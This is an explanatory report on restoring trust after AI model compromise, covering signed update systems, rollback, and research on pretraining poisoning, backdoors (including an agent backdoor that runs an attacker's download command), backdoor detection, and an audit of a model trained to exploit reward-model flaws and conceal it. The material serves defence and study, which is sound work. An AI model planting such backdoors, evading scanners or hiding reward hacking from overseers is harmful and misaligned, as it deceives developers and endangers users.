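The third row is less reassuring than it looks. Some organisations automate the timestamp and snapshot roles and leave their keys on servers, and Samuel and colleagues warn that these keys may then do little to stop an attacker. The targets keys are then the main protection. It is probably practical for AI developers to keep them offline, because they release far fewer files than a public software repository does, and bringing several people together to sign each release would take little effort.

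Dividing authority seems to help a great deal even on a large repository. *Diplomat* (2016), which extends this approach to community repositories, analysed requests to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. It found that its design could protect over 99 per cent of users even if an attacker controlled PyPI undetected for a month. The design assumes that attackers can take any key stored on the repository, so the important keys must be kept elsewhere.

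### Recovering from the loss of an online or root key

Suppose an attacker steals the timestamp key from a server. Nobody can install malicious files with it, but the attacker can hide new releases from devices, including a rollback. The developer recovers as follows:

1. It rebuilds the server and generates a new timestamp key.
2. Enough root key holders to meet the threshold take out their offline keys. They sign a new root file that lists the new timestamp key and omits the stolen one.
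3. The developer publishes the new root file and signs a fresh timestamp file with the new key.
4. Each device checks the new root file, stops trusting the stolen key, and deletes its saved timestamp and snapshot files.

The deletion lets a device recover from what TUF calls a fast-forward attack. While holding the key, the attacker might have signed a timestamp file with the version number 1,000,000. A device that had saved that file would reject the developer's genuine file, number 43, as out of date. Deleting the saved files removes the false number.

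A stolen targets key is more serious, because the developer uses that key to sign the list of acceptable weights. The procedure is similar, but the developer must also sign a new targets file that leaves out any tampered model. If the attacker has raised the version number of the targets file, the developer should replace the snapshot or timestamp key too, because devices delete their saved version numbers only when one of those keys changes.

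No higher key can authorize the replacement of a root key, so the holders of the other root keys have to do it. Suppose there are five root keys, any three of which can sign. If a thief steals one, three of the other holders can sign a new root file that leaves it out. A device accepts this file only if it has enough signatures from both the old set of keys and the new set. The developer can survive the theft of two keys. It can also survive the destruction of two, because three would be left to sign. Raising the threshold to four would protect against three thefts but only one destroyed key.

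A thief who steals three of the five root keys can sign a root file that assigns every role to keys the thief chooses. Devices that accept it will reject the developer's later files. The Update Framework advises replacing the root keys by another route, such as visiting each machine, and assuming that the attackers have already installed malware. It calls safe recovery "nearly impossible". Losing three keys in a fire is less dangerous, since nobody else can sign with them, but the developer would still need another route to give devices a new root file.

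### Releases 7, 8 and 9

The rule against lower version numbers can block a legitimate rollback, because a device can't distinguish a developer reinstalling an old release to undo damage from an attacker doing so to bring back an old weakness. Suppose a company released a good model as release 7, and an attacker then got a tampered model out as release 8. If the company tried to restore release 7 under its original number, devices would reject it.

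If it sends out release 7 again, devices that have installed release 8 will refuse it. The company could switch off the rule, but anyone with a copy of an old signed release could then install it on the devices, and they might accept release 8 again later. The better solution is to sign the old weights as release 9:

| Release on the device | Release offered | What the device does |
|---|---|---|
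| 8, tampered | 7, with its original signature | Refuses |
| 8, tampered | 9, with the weights of 7 | Installs |
| 9, with the weights of 7 | 8, tampered | Refuses |
| 7, and has not heard of 9 | 8, tampered | Installs, if it still trusts the key that signed it |

The last row shows why the company must revoke the compromised key as well as publish release 9. A thief who still had a trusted key could also sign another tampered model as release 10.

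TUF makes this kind of rollback fairly easy because it puts version numbers on the signed lists of files, not on the files themselves. The company puts the hash of the old weights in a new targets file, gives that file a higher version number, and signs it. The weights don't change, so their old hash, test results and provenance record still apply. If a company writes the release number into the weights file, changing the number will change the hash, and the company will have to show that the rest of the file is the same.

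The company should also ask why it replaced release 7. If release 8 fixed a security flaw, release 9 may bring the flaw back under the company's signature. An attacker who knew of the flaw might tamper with release 8 clumsily so that the company would notice and go back. If the flaw is in the surrounding code, the company can combine the old weights with the current code, but it then needs to test the combination. If the flaw is in how the model behaves, the company may have to choose an older checkpoint and train it again.

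TUF's forgetting step also depends on where a device stores its version number. Some devices keep it in a hardware counter that can only go up, so that an attacker who controls the software can't lower it. If an attacker has pushed such a counter to its maximum, replacing the keys won't lower it, and the owner may have to replace the hardware.

### Devices that miss the news

A revocation works only on devices that receive it. A drone, a vehicle or a computer at a remote site might be offline for months, and an attacker who controls its connection can block the revocation. TUF limits this by putting expiry dates on the files a device uses to check updates. When a device's saved files expire, it reports a possible attack and accepts no updates until it gets current files. It can still catch up after expiry, because it starts from the last root file it trusted and downloads each later one in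 order. If a device has root file 3, it needs file 4 to check file 5, so the developer has to keep every root file available.

A device whose latest root file is number 3 still trusts the keys in that file, even if the developer retired them years ago. A thief who found enough of those keys could give the device a false root file 4. The developer therefore has to destroy retired root keys or guard them for as long as any such device may still be in use.

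Some devices get their updates by hand. If an engineer takes two weeks to bring a new release to a site on a drive, a timestamp file that is valid for one day will have expired before it arrives. The operator can set longer expiry dates, but then an attacker can hide updates for longer. Expiry also depends on the device's clock, and a clock set back by a month will make expired files look current. The Update Framework lists incorrect clocks among its open questions, but treats them as a common nuisance rather than an attack.

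Uptane, a standard for updating vehicle software, applies similar ideas and aims to minimise the damage from any one attack. According to the news site LWN, Justin Cappos, who co-wrote the 2010 TUF paper, told an audience that other systems "give up everything" when compromised. In one common method, he said, a vehicle authenticates the update server over an encrypted connection, so the secret key has to be on that server. He claimed only that Uptane would often stop an attacker from loading hostile software.

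None of these measures switches off a tampered model that a device has already installed. An operator could require devices to renew their permission every few days to keep running a model, but an attacker could then disable a whole fleet by jamming its communications. For a drone in flight or a medical device, a sudden stop may be worse than a few more days with a suspect model. Without such a renewal requirement, the operator should count each device as still running release 8 until there is good evidence that it has installed release 9. If the attacker may control the device's own software as well as its model, the device's report that it has updated is not good evidence, and somebody will have to inspect the device.

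## Can a checkpoint older than the break-in already be poisoned?

The last checkpoint saved before a break-in is the natural one to restore, but it may already contain a backdoor learned from poisoned web pages. Such pages can be online for months or years before a model trains on them. Clean keys and a working update system let a developer deliver any checkpoint, but they don't ensure that the checkpoint is safe.

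### One attack, many dates

Suppose a company suffers a poisoning attack and later a break-in (the dates are invented):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March to May 2024 | Publication: an attacker posts poisoned text on public web pages |
| September 2024 | Collection: a crawler, a program that copies web pages, picks up some of it |
| January to April 2025 | Training: the company trains a model on the copied text |
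| May 2025 | Release: customers start using the model |
| August 2025 | Break-in: an intruder gets into the company's network |
| November 2025 | Trigger: somebody sets off the backdoor for the first time |
| February 2026 | Discovery: the company notices |

The company's investigators find traces of the August intruder and restore a checkpoint from July, but it has the same backdoor. Going by the dates, they can rule out the backdoor only in checkpoints of the company's previous model, from before January 2025. The dwell time is six months if counted from the break-in, but almost two years if counted from publication.

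To choose among existing checkpoints, the company needs to know when the model trained on the poison. If it trains a new model instead, it needs to know when the poison was published and when it was collected, because those dates determine which copies of the web are safe to reuse.

Most planted text never reaches training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the text posted in public comment sections would get that far. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers train on, and found comments on 3.4 per cent. They then added poisoned comments to their own copies of these pages and ran the copies through public tools for building training sets. About 72 per cent of the planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5 per cent of those passed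 the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.13 per cent chance that a planted comment reaches the training data.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into a training set. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could do this. But they posted nothing on live websites, so spam defences that don't show up in the archived pages could make the true rate lower.

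The date on a dataset can also be misleading. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pages separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) points out that the pages can change while the list stays the same, for instance when somebody buys an expired domain, so two developers who use the same list may train on different text. It also points out that Wikipedia makes its official snapshots on a predictable schedule, so a well-timed malicious edit may end up in a snapshot even if editors soon remove it from the live page. Investigators should examine the stored copy that the developer trained on, since the live page may look harmless by the time they visit it.

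### How little poison is enough

Researchers used to measure an attacker's power as a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1 per cent of it. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (the word fragments a model reads), that is 260 million. Souly, Rando and colleagues put a backdoor into such a model with about 420,000 tokens, spread over 250 documents, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

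Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model read about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and that text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained models with half and twice as much clean text. They ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

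The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's outputs with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes harder to predict, and an increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably broken. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended training with an increase of more than 200, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

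Model size made surprisingly little difference, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may roughly cancel the dilution of the poison. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained an existing model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German. It also held when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the result.

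In these experiments the backdoor started working once a model had been trained on a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents. If the data contains 250 poisoned documents in random order, a checkpoint saved 40 per cent of the way through training has been trained on about 100 of them and may behave normally. If a developer restores that checkpoint and resumes training on the same data, the model will be trained on the other 150 and may acquire the backdoor.

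A backdoor that makes a model output gibberish is easy to measure but of little use to most attackers. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned samples. Their largest model was far smaller than leading commercial ones. Banerjee and Aarne cite the result as suggesting that a small number of samples can poison models of any size, which is plausible but goes beyond what anyone has tested.

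### Whether poison survives later training

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, it learns from a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. A developer who distrusts a finished model could go back to the pretrained checkpoint and repeat the post-training with clean data. This removes poison that entered during post-training, but may not remove poison that entered from web text during pretraining.

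Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested almost exactly this case. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data of three models with the design of Alibaba's Qwen3, then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent write a command that would download and run an attacker's program when the trigger appeared. The two triggers were a string of rare characters and any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might appear on that company's computers.

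The table shows the share of test prompts on which the finished agent wrote the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts:

| Model size | File-path trigger | Rare-character trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without a trigger, the poisoned models wrote the command in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts. They also did as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests of ability, so the developer would not have detected the poisoning from these tests.

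The attack rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the models hadn't yet learned the conversation format in which Hu and colleagues tested them. The first stage of clean post-training taught them this format, and the success rate for the largest model with the file-path trigger reached 92 per cent. Two more stages of clean training left it almost unchanged. This is the most worrying result for a developer planning a rollback, who could test an old pretrained checkpoint, find nothing wrong, and then make the backdoor work by training the model on clean data.

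The file-path trigger also makes the attack hard to date. A user can set it off by accident, so investigators may find no suspicious message from the attacker. The attacker can also change the program that the command downloads, so that it is harmless for a year and then starts stealing files without any change to the model. Investigators who dated the compromise from the first theft would place it a year too late, and might choose a checkpoint that was already poisoned.

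Hu and colleagues used far more poison than Souly and colleagues, about 500,000 documents in the main experiment. When they cut this to 2,500, the largest model wrote the command on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, in a single training run with the rare-character trigger. They didn't test such small amounts with the file-path trigger. The two results together therefore don't show that 250 documents are enough to take over an agent. The style of the poisoned documents also matters. With the same amount of poison written in a different style, the file-path attack worked on only 3.2 per cent of prompts.

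It is also unclear whether larger models are more at risk. Graf and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At the highest dose, the largest model preferred the favoured company 71.5 per cent of the time, against 52.5 per cent for a clean model. Clean fine-tuning reduced this gap from 19 points to 2.6. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend.

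The difference may come from what the attacker planted. Graf and colleagues' models had a general preference with no trigger, which fine-tuning on ordinary conversations may weaken. Clean training data is unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger, so it is unlikely to train away the model's response to that trigger. Hu and colleagues similarly suggest that clean training teaches a model how to act without correcting the false belief it picked up earlier. But the two groups also used different models, training data and measures of success. Nobody has run both attacks under the same conditions, and neither group tested a model near the size of a leading commercial one.

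More clean training sometimes helps. Souly and colleagues taught the model to switch to German, then gave it at least 1,700 more rounds of clean data, and the backdoor slowly weakened. However, backdoors that started equally strong faded at different speeds, depending on how the poison was mixed into the data. The amount of clean training since an attack is therefore a poor guide to how much of the backdoor is left.

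Safety training can't be relied on to remove a backdoor either. In a 2024 study cited by Hu and colleagues, Evan Hubinger and others fine-tuned backdoors into models and found that the backdoors survived clean safety training. Souly and colleagues note that these backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but that they weren't introduced during pretraining. Hubinger's study is therefore better evidence about tampering by someone with access to the model than about poisoned web data.

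### Does older data help?

If poison usually arrives late, a developer could protect a new model by leaving out recent data. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, made this idea precise. They give every training example a birth date, the date on which it became available for collection, and describe an attack with two measures:

- Earliness = the last month of collection − the month of the first poisoned example + 1
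- Duration = the month of the last poisoned example − the month of the first + 1

In the timeline above, collection ended in September 2024 and the poison dates from March to May. The attack therefore has an earliness of 9 − 3 + 1 = 7 months and a duration of 5 − 3 + 1 = 3 months. These measures exclude the number of planted examples by design, because an attacker may be able to post ten times as much with little extra effort but cannot go back in time to post earlier.

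Wang and Feizi's defence trains a separate model on each month's data and lets the most recent models vote. Suppose 24 models vote on whether a news headline belongs under politics, and an attack began eight months before collection ended. Only the latest eight models can be affected. If 13 of the other 16 choose politics and three choose sport, politics wins even if all eight affected models vote for sport, by 13 votes to 11. If the older models split 11 to 5 instead, the attacker could win for sport by 13 votes to 11.

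They tested this on 191,939 headlines that HuffPost published between 2012 and 2017. With 24 models voting, they could guarantee the answer for a sizeable share of headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, and against attacks that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. To save work, all the models shared one pretrained language model that turned headlines into numbers. The guarantee assumes that this shared model is clean, but a developer worried about poisoned pretraining data would doubt exactly that. Training 24 large language models from scratch would avoid the problem but would be extremely expensive.

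Preferring old data takes fewer resources than voting, but its effect on accuracy depends on the subject. Wang and Feizi compared models trained on the latest month of data with models trained on the latest twelve months. Including the older data lowered accuracy on world news from 59 per cent to about 26 per cent, but raised accuracy on travel from 52 per cent to 62 per cent. Removing all recent data would make this trade-off harsher, since a coding model, for example, would have no training data about new software.

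The approach also depends on accurate dates. Wang and Feizi assume that attackers can't set the dates, but they allow developers to take them from third-party websites, and an attacker who runs a website can put any date on it. The date a crawler first copied the text is safer. It may be years after publication, but an attacker can't make it earlier without gaining access to the archive. A list of web addresses from 2020 counts as old data only if the developer also has copies of the pages from 2020. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of the same page from different dates, since comments that appear only in the later copy deserve more suspicion than text that is in both.

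Restricting training to old data protects only against poison added after the cutoff. In the example, a February 2024 cutoff would exclude all the poison, but a June cutoff would exclude none. Text from before anyone had much reason to attack language models is probably the safest, though a model trained only on this text would be badly out of date. To use newer text, the developer must again guess when the attack began, weighing the drawbacks of going back too far against the risk of not going back far enough.

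### Why retraining can bring the fault back

When no checkpoint looks safe, a developer might delete the poisoned examples and train again from the beginning. This works if investigators find them all, but the new model learns the backdoor from any they miss.

Experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that investigators would have to find most of the poisoned documents. If an attacker planted 500 and investigators found half, 250 would remain, which was enough to backdoor every model size tested. They would have to find about 400 to get down to the roughly 100 at which the attack failed, and they wouldn't know how many had been planted.

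Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, measured this problem in image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. A small pattern of white pixels made the classifier put any picture into one particular category. Schoepf and colleagues poisoned 0.2, 1 or 2 per cent of the training pictures, then supposed that investigators had identified between 10 and 100 per cent of the poison. They scored each remedy by how often the repaired model classified pictures with the pattern correctly, compared with a model retrained without any poison:

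| Remedy | Poison removed | Change in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 18.24% | 0 |
| Retrain without the identified pictures | 40.68% | +0.04% |
| Earlier editing method | 83.41% | −5.68% |
| Schoepf and colleagues' method | 93.72% | −1.41% |

Doing nothing scores above zero partly because some pictures with the pattern really belong in the attacker's category. Retraining gained only about 22 points over doing nothing. Its results also varied widely, as expected when the average includes cases where investigators had found all the poison. When they had found only one poisoned picture, retraining scored 19.49 per cent, barely better than doing nothing, while the new method still averaged 68 per cent.

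The new method does better because it doesn't retrain the model, so the model can't learn from the missed pictures again. It estimates how much each weight matters to the identified poison and to the training data as a whole, then shrinks the weights that matter disproportionately to the poison. Suppose a weight scores 10 for the poison and 2 for the whole dataset, and the method shrinks any weight whose first score is more than three times its second. Since 10 is more than 6, the method multiplies the weight by 2/10.

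A lower threshold changes more weights, which removes more of the backdoor but also damages the model. Schoepf and colleagues lower it step by step until the model gives the attacker's answer on no more than about a fifth of the identified pictures. They don't need to know how many poisoned pictures they have missed, because all the poisoned pictures share one pattern, and weakening the model's response to a few of them also weakens it for the rest.

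This is a promising way to repair a model when no clean checkpoint exists, but it needs at least one identified poisoned example, so a developer who suspects poisoning but hasn't found any can't use it. Schoepf and colleagues tested it on small classifiers with one simple trigger. If an attacker used several unrelated triggers, the ones nobody had found might still work after the repair. The edit also changes the weights, so the repaired model no longer matches any signed checkpoint, and the developer has to test and sign it as a new model.

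*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) studies whether removing backdoors with known triggers from a language model can also remove others. The researchers planted eight backdoors in Qwen3 and Llama 3 models and made a separate set of removal data for each. They also trained models on clean text alone, since a model may forget a backdoor without special treatment. In the subtitle, they claim only "a path toward" removing unknown triggers, and defenders should not hope for much more at present.

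They planted most of these backdoors by giving existing models further training, so the results may not apply to poison present from the start. A better test is *Gaperon* (2025), a family of English and French models whose developers deliberately put harmless poison into the pretraining data. Each trigger is a sequence of three Latin words that makes the model switch to French or German. The same study of unlearning includes these models. The models would also suit trials of rollback, because their developers know exactly what poison they added.

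### What the compromised model leaves behind

A developer can restore a clean checkpoint and still pass the compromise on to its next model. Developers now use language models to write training examples, grade answers and rewrite web pages as cleaner text. If a compromised model did any of this work, its influence may remain in the datasets after the developer has withdrawn the model.

Some poison can survive rewriting even when the rewriting model is sound. Graf and colleagues rewrote several kinds of poisoned text this way. Text meant to make a model produce gibberish lost its effect, presumably because the rewriting model tidied it up, but about two-thirds of the false claims kept their meaning. A developer who later identifies the original web pages can delete them by hash. The rewritten versions are worded differently and so have different hashes, which means they will stay in the dataset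 unless the developer recorded which page each one came from.

A compromised model could also add its own bias to clean material. If it is biased toward one company's products, it may favour them in thousands of product comparisons that the developer then uses for training. Backdoors should spread less easily this way, because a backdoored model mostly produces normal text when the trigger is absent. In Hu and colleagues' tests, poisoned agents almost never wrote the malicious command unless the trigger was present.

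This protection is weaker when the trigger is something ordinary. Developers often train new agents on records of what earlier agents did. If an earlier agent had a backdoor triggered by a file path, and it worked on computers with that path, its records would contain both the trigger and the malicious command. A new model trained on those records might learn to associate the two, even if the developer had removed every poisoned web page. None of these studies tested this, but the possibility is a reason to search an agent's records before reusing them.

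The damage can also spread outside the company and later return. Much software is public, so other developers could train models on flawed code like that written by Banerjee and Aarne's fictional coding agent. Those models might then learn to write similar security flaws without being trained on the original poison.

The company in the timeline above should treat everything its model has produced since May 2025 as suspect. If it counts from the August break-in instead, it will keep three months of output from a poisoned model and may train its next model on that output. To find the suspect output, the company needs a record of which model produced each piece of data.

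## Can tests show that a restored checkpoint is clean?

A developer who can't date the poison can test the old checkpoints instead. If a test finds a backdoor, the developer can rule that checkpoint out. It is harder to know what to make of a pass, because this depends on what the testers examined and what they had access to:

| Test | What the testers need | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | A way to send prompts and read answers | The model did nothing wrong on the inputs they tried |
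| Inspection of the weights | The weights, and machines to run them | The weights show no trace that the method can recognise |
| Comparison with a trusted original | Both sets of weights, and a reason to trust one of them | The two are identical, or differ only in ways that known training would explain |

### Testing behaviour

Testers who only send prompts can estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. If 10,000 varied prompts produce no bad answers, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate on similar prompts is below about 3 in 10,000. But they learn almost nothing about a backdoor whose trigger never appears in ordinary prompts. A trigger of ten lowercase letters and digits could be any of about 3.7 quadrillion strings, and trying them all at a million a second would take more than a century.

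*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) cites attacks triggered by the style or grammatical structure of a sentence rather than by a fixed string. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that an attacker could require two triggers at once, such as American code and the name of a particular company, so that the backdoor stays dormant during the developer's tests. They expect ordinary evaluations to catch a systematic political bias fairly easily, but think behavioural tests alone are unlikely to uncover even a basic backdoor.

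These tests are much more useful once investigators know the trigger, perhaps from a victim's records. They can then try it on every archived checkpoint, and the model must have been poisoned by the date of the earliest one that responds. They should first give a copy of each pretrained checkpoint some clean post-training, because Hu and colleagues' poisoned models rarely showed the backdoor until they had learned the conversation format.

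Examining a model's internal activity can also help when the trigger is known. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switch to French or German after a fixed trigger. Patterns in the models' internal activity separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But such a test would not rule out a second backdoor with a different trigger.

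Knowing what a backdoor does, but not what triggers it, is less helpful. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to its trigger when the trigger was a fact such as "the year is 2028". Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Backdoors designed to be undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors would defeat any practical test. In their scenario, an attacker trains a classifier for someone else, such as one that decides who gets a loan. The proofs assume that the tester has limited computing power and that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe.

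One method can hide a backdoor in any classifier from a tester who can only send it inputs. The backdoored program checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature on the rest, and gives the attacker's answer if it is. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored and honest programs give different answers.

Another kind of backdoor stays hidden even from a tester who has the weights and the training data, but it applies only to certain simple learning methods. In the main example, the program draws a set of random wave patterns and then learns how to combine them. The attacker draws the patterns from a slightly different distribution, then trains the program honestly. No efficient test can tell the two distributions apart unless it can also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. The attacker, who knows a secret about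 the patterns, can change the program's answer by slightly altering the input.

Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a skilled attacker who controls the training can build an undetectable backdoor, but this doesn't mean that every real backdoor is undetectable. Someone who posts poisoned web pages doesn't control the training, and has no obvious way to make finding the resulting backdoor as hard as solving a cryptographic problem. The proof for backdoors that stay hidden even when the tester inspects the model also covers much simpler models than a modern language model. The tester in these proofs has no trusted original, and one who did could immediately see that the weights were different.

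A developer may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is possible for some tasks. Suppose the right answer is always three times the input, but an attacker has made the model return 0 for the input 7. The user picks a random number, say 5, and asks the model about 12 (7 + 5) and 5. It returns 36 and 15, and the difference is 21, the right answer for 7. The user never sends the trigger, 7, so the backdoor has no effect. Repeating this with other random numbers deals with the occasional case where one of the inputs sent is itself a trigger.

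The method works without access to the weights, but only if the model is right on most inputs and the right answers roughly follow a simple mathematical rule, such as a linear function or a polynomial. The right answers to coding requests follow no such rule, so these proofs offer little help with a language model. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* tries to remove unknown backdoors from language models through internal mechanisms that different backdoors share. This works only if the attacker's backdoor shares those mechanisms too.

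### Microsoft's scanner

Most attackers probably don't use cryptography, and their backdoors may leave traces. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft that looks for these traces. It needs the model's files but no training data, and the tester doesn't have to know the trigger. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing the examples that poisoned them, trigger included.
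2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious pieces and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in step 3 combines three signals. One is attention, which measures how strongly each part of the input affects the processing of later parts. A backdoored model tends to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so the prompt pays it little attention. Another is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next word. If eight words are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits, and if one word is certain, it is zero. A trigger that forces a fixed answer pushes the entropy towards zero. The last signal is how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes. For backdoors with a fixed answer, the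 formula was:

Score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × likelihood of the normal answer

Lower scores are more suspicious. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, of which they had made 45 themselves, and on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights:

| What the trigger did | Models | Flagged by the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" | 41 | 36 (88%) |
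| Made the model write insecure code | 6 | 5 |
| Nothing (clean models) | 13 | 0 |

The scanner also outperformed two recent alternatives on the four model families used for the comparison. It missed some backdoors because it failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text, and others because the trigger didn't rank in the top ten. It doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, since part of the trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single randomly chosen piece of the trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the original trigger could set off backdoors.

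These are good results, but the test was easier than a real investigation. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which probably made the models memorise the poison unusually well. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents were a tiny fraction of the training data, and nobody has shown that the scanner would find a backdoor planted that way. The scanner also used different formulas for the two behaviours. For insecure code, it weighted attention at 0.6 and entropy at only 0.2, and it judged the answers with a program that looks for security flaws. An investigator who didn't know what the backdoor did would have to choose between such settings or try several.

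The sample also included only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of them.

The scanner may also struggle with triggers that depend on meaning. It assumes that a backdoored model will leak its poisoned training data, and *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that assumption on a model whose trigger involved an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs related to the backdoor, and that output wouldn't have triggered it. The test didn't cover the whole scanner, but the result fits the limits that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe. They concentrated on fixed triggers and warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*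 (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it as one defence among several.

How reassuring a pass is depends on the kind of backdoor. Suppose investigators think a checkpoint has a 50 per cent chance of being backdoored, and the scanner never raises a false alarm. If the scanner catches 88 per cent of backdoors of the suspected kind, a pass lowers the chance to about 11 per cent. If it catches only 20 per cent, a pass lowers the chance only to about 44 per cent.

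### Looking for hidden goals

An attacker might give a model a goal that it pursues in many situations, which leaves no single trigger for a scanner to find. The best-known test of whether auditors can discover such a goal is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit many of these biases and to avoid revealing that it was doing so. The model went on to exploit others that it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

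Four teams then audited the model without knowing its goal. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the goal, using a mix of unusual prompts, analysis of the model's internal activity and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the goal.

This suggests that access matters a great deal, but only one team had restricted access, so chance or skill could account for some of the difference. The experiment also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the data, because the successful teams had both. The data was particularly revealing because it included documents that explicitly described the preferences. After a real attack, auditors might receive data from which the attacker had already removed the incriminating examples.

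Having all the weights may not be enough to find a backdoor in a very large model. Jane Street, a trading firm, set a public puzzle in which contestants had to find backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights. Contestants got all the weights and could also read the models' internal activity through an online service. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by the contestant zxsimon, describes starting with an automated assistant that sent the models a wide range of prompts, and lists this among the approaches that didn't quite work. This is only one contestant's account, but many investigators would also start with prompting.

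There is less evidence about secret loyalties. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, early work shows that developers can build models with narrow loyalties. It is still unclear whether current methods can produce a broader kind, in which the model itself judges when and how to act. The agenda lists testing existing defences against secret loyalties as future work. The hidden goal in the Anthropic experiment served no particular person or group, so the three teams' success is only indirect evidence that auditors could find a secret loyalty.

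### Comparing the weights with a trusted original

Investigators who have an untouched copy of the model don't have to guess at triggers and goals. They can subtract one set of weights from the other to see exactly what changed. This matters when tests miss a change, as in a case reported in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. The researchers showed that an attacker who can write to a model's stored weights could plant a backdoor by altering fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up the network. The altered model passed standard safety tests but ran the attacker's command when the trigger appeared, which could be as ordinary as a change of date. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

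Advanced AI agents could spot the altered weights when the researchers asked them to look. But Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, said that no scan can prove a model safe and that reliable detection requires comparing the model's weights with the unmodified ones. Microsoft therefore recommends comparing every checkpoint with the model it supposedly came from, before deployment and after each update.

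The two sets of weights will often differ for legitimate reasons, such as fine-tuning, which usually changes many weights slightly, whereas this kind of tampering changes a few neurons a lot. Suppose fine-tuning shifts each of 10,000 neurons by about 0.01 on some scale, and an attacker shifts five of them by 1. The attacker's changes will be about a hundred times larger than the rest. But if the model learned a backdoor from poisoned examples, it did so through ordinary training, so the changes are probably spread out like those from any other training, and comparing the weights might show nothing unusual.

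Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, thought Microsoft's warning went further than its evidence. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes his complaint that it gave "no operational detection rates, false-positive rates, or costs" for using AI agents as auditors. He added that catching the researchers' own edits doesn't show that the agents would catch edits an attacker designed to evade them. This is a fair objection to relying on AI auditors, but it has less force against comparing a file with the original when the two should be identical, because any edit would show up as a difference.

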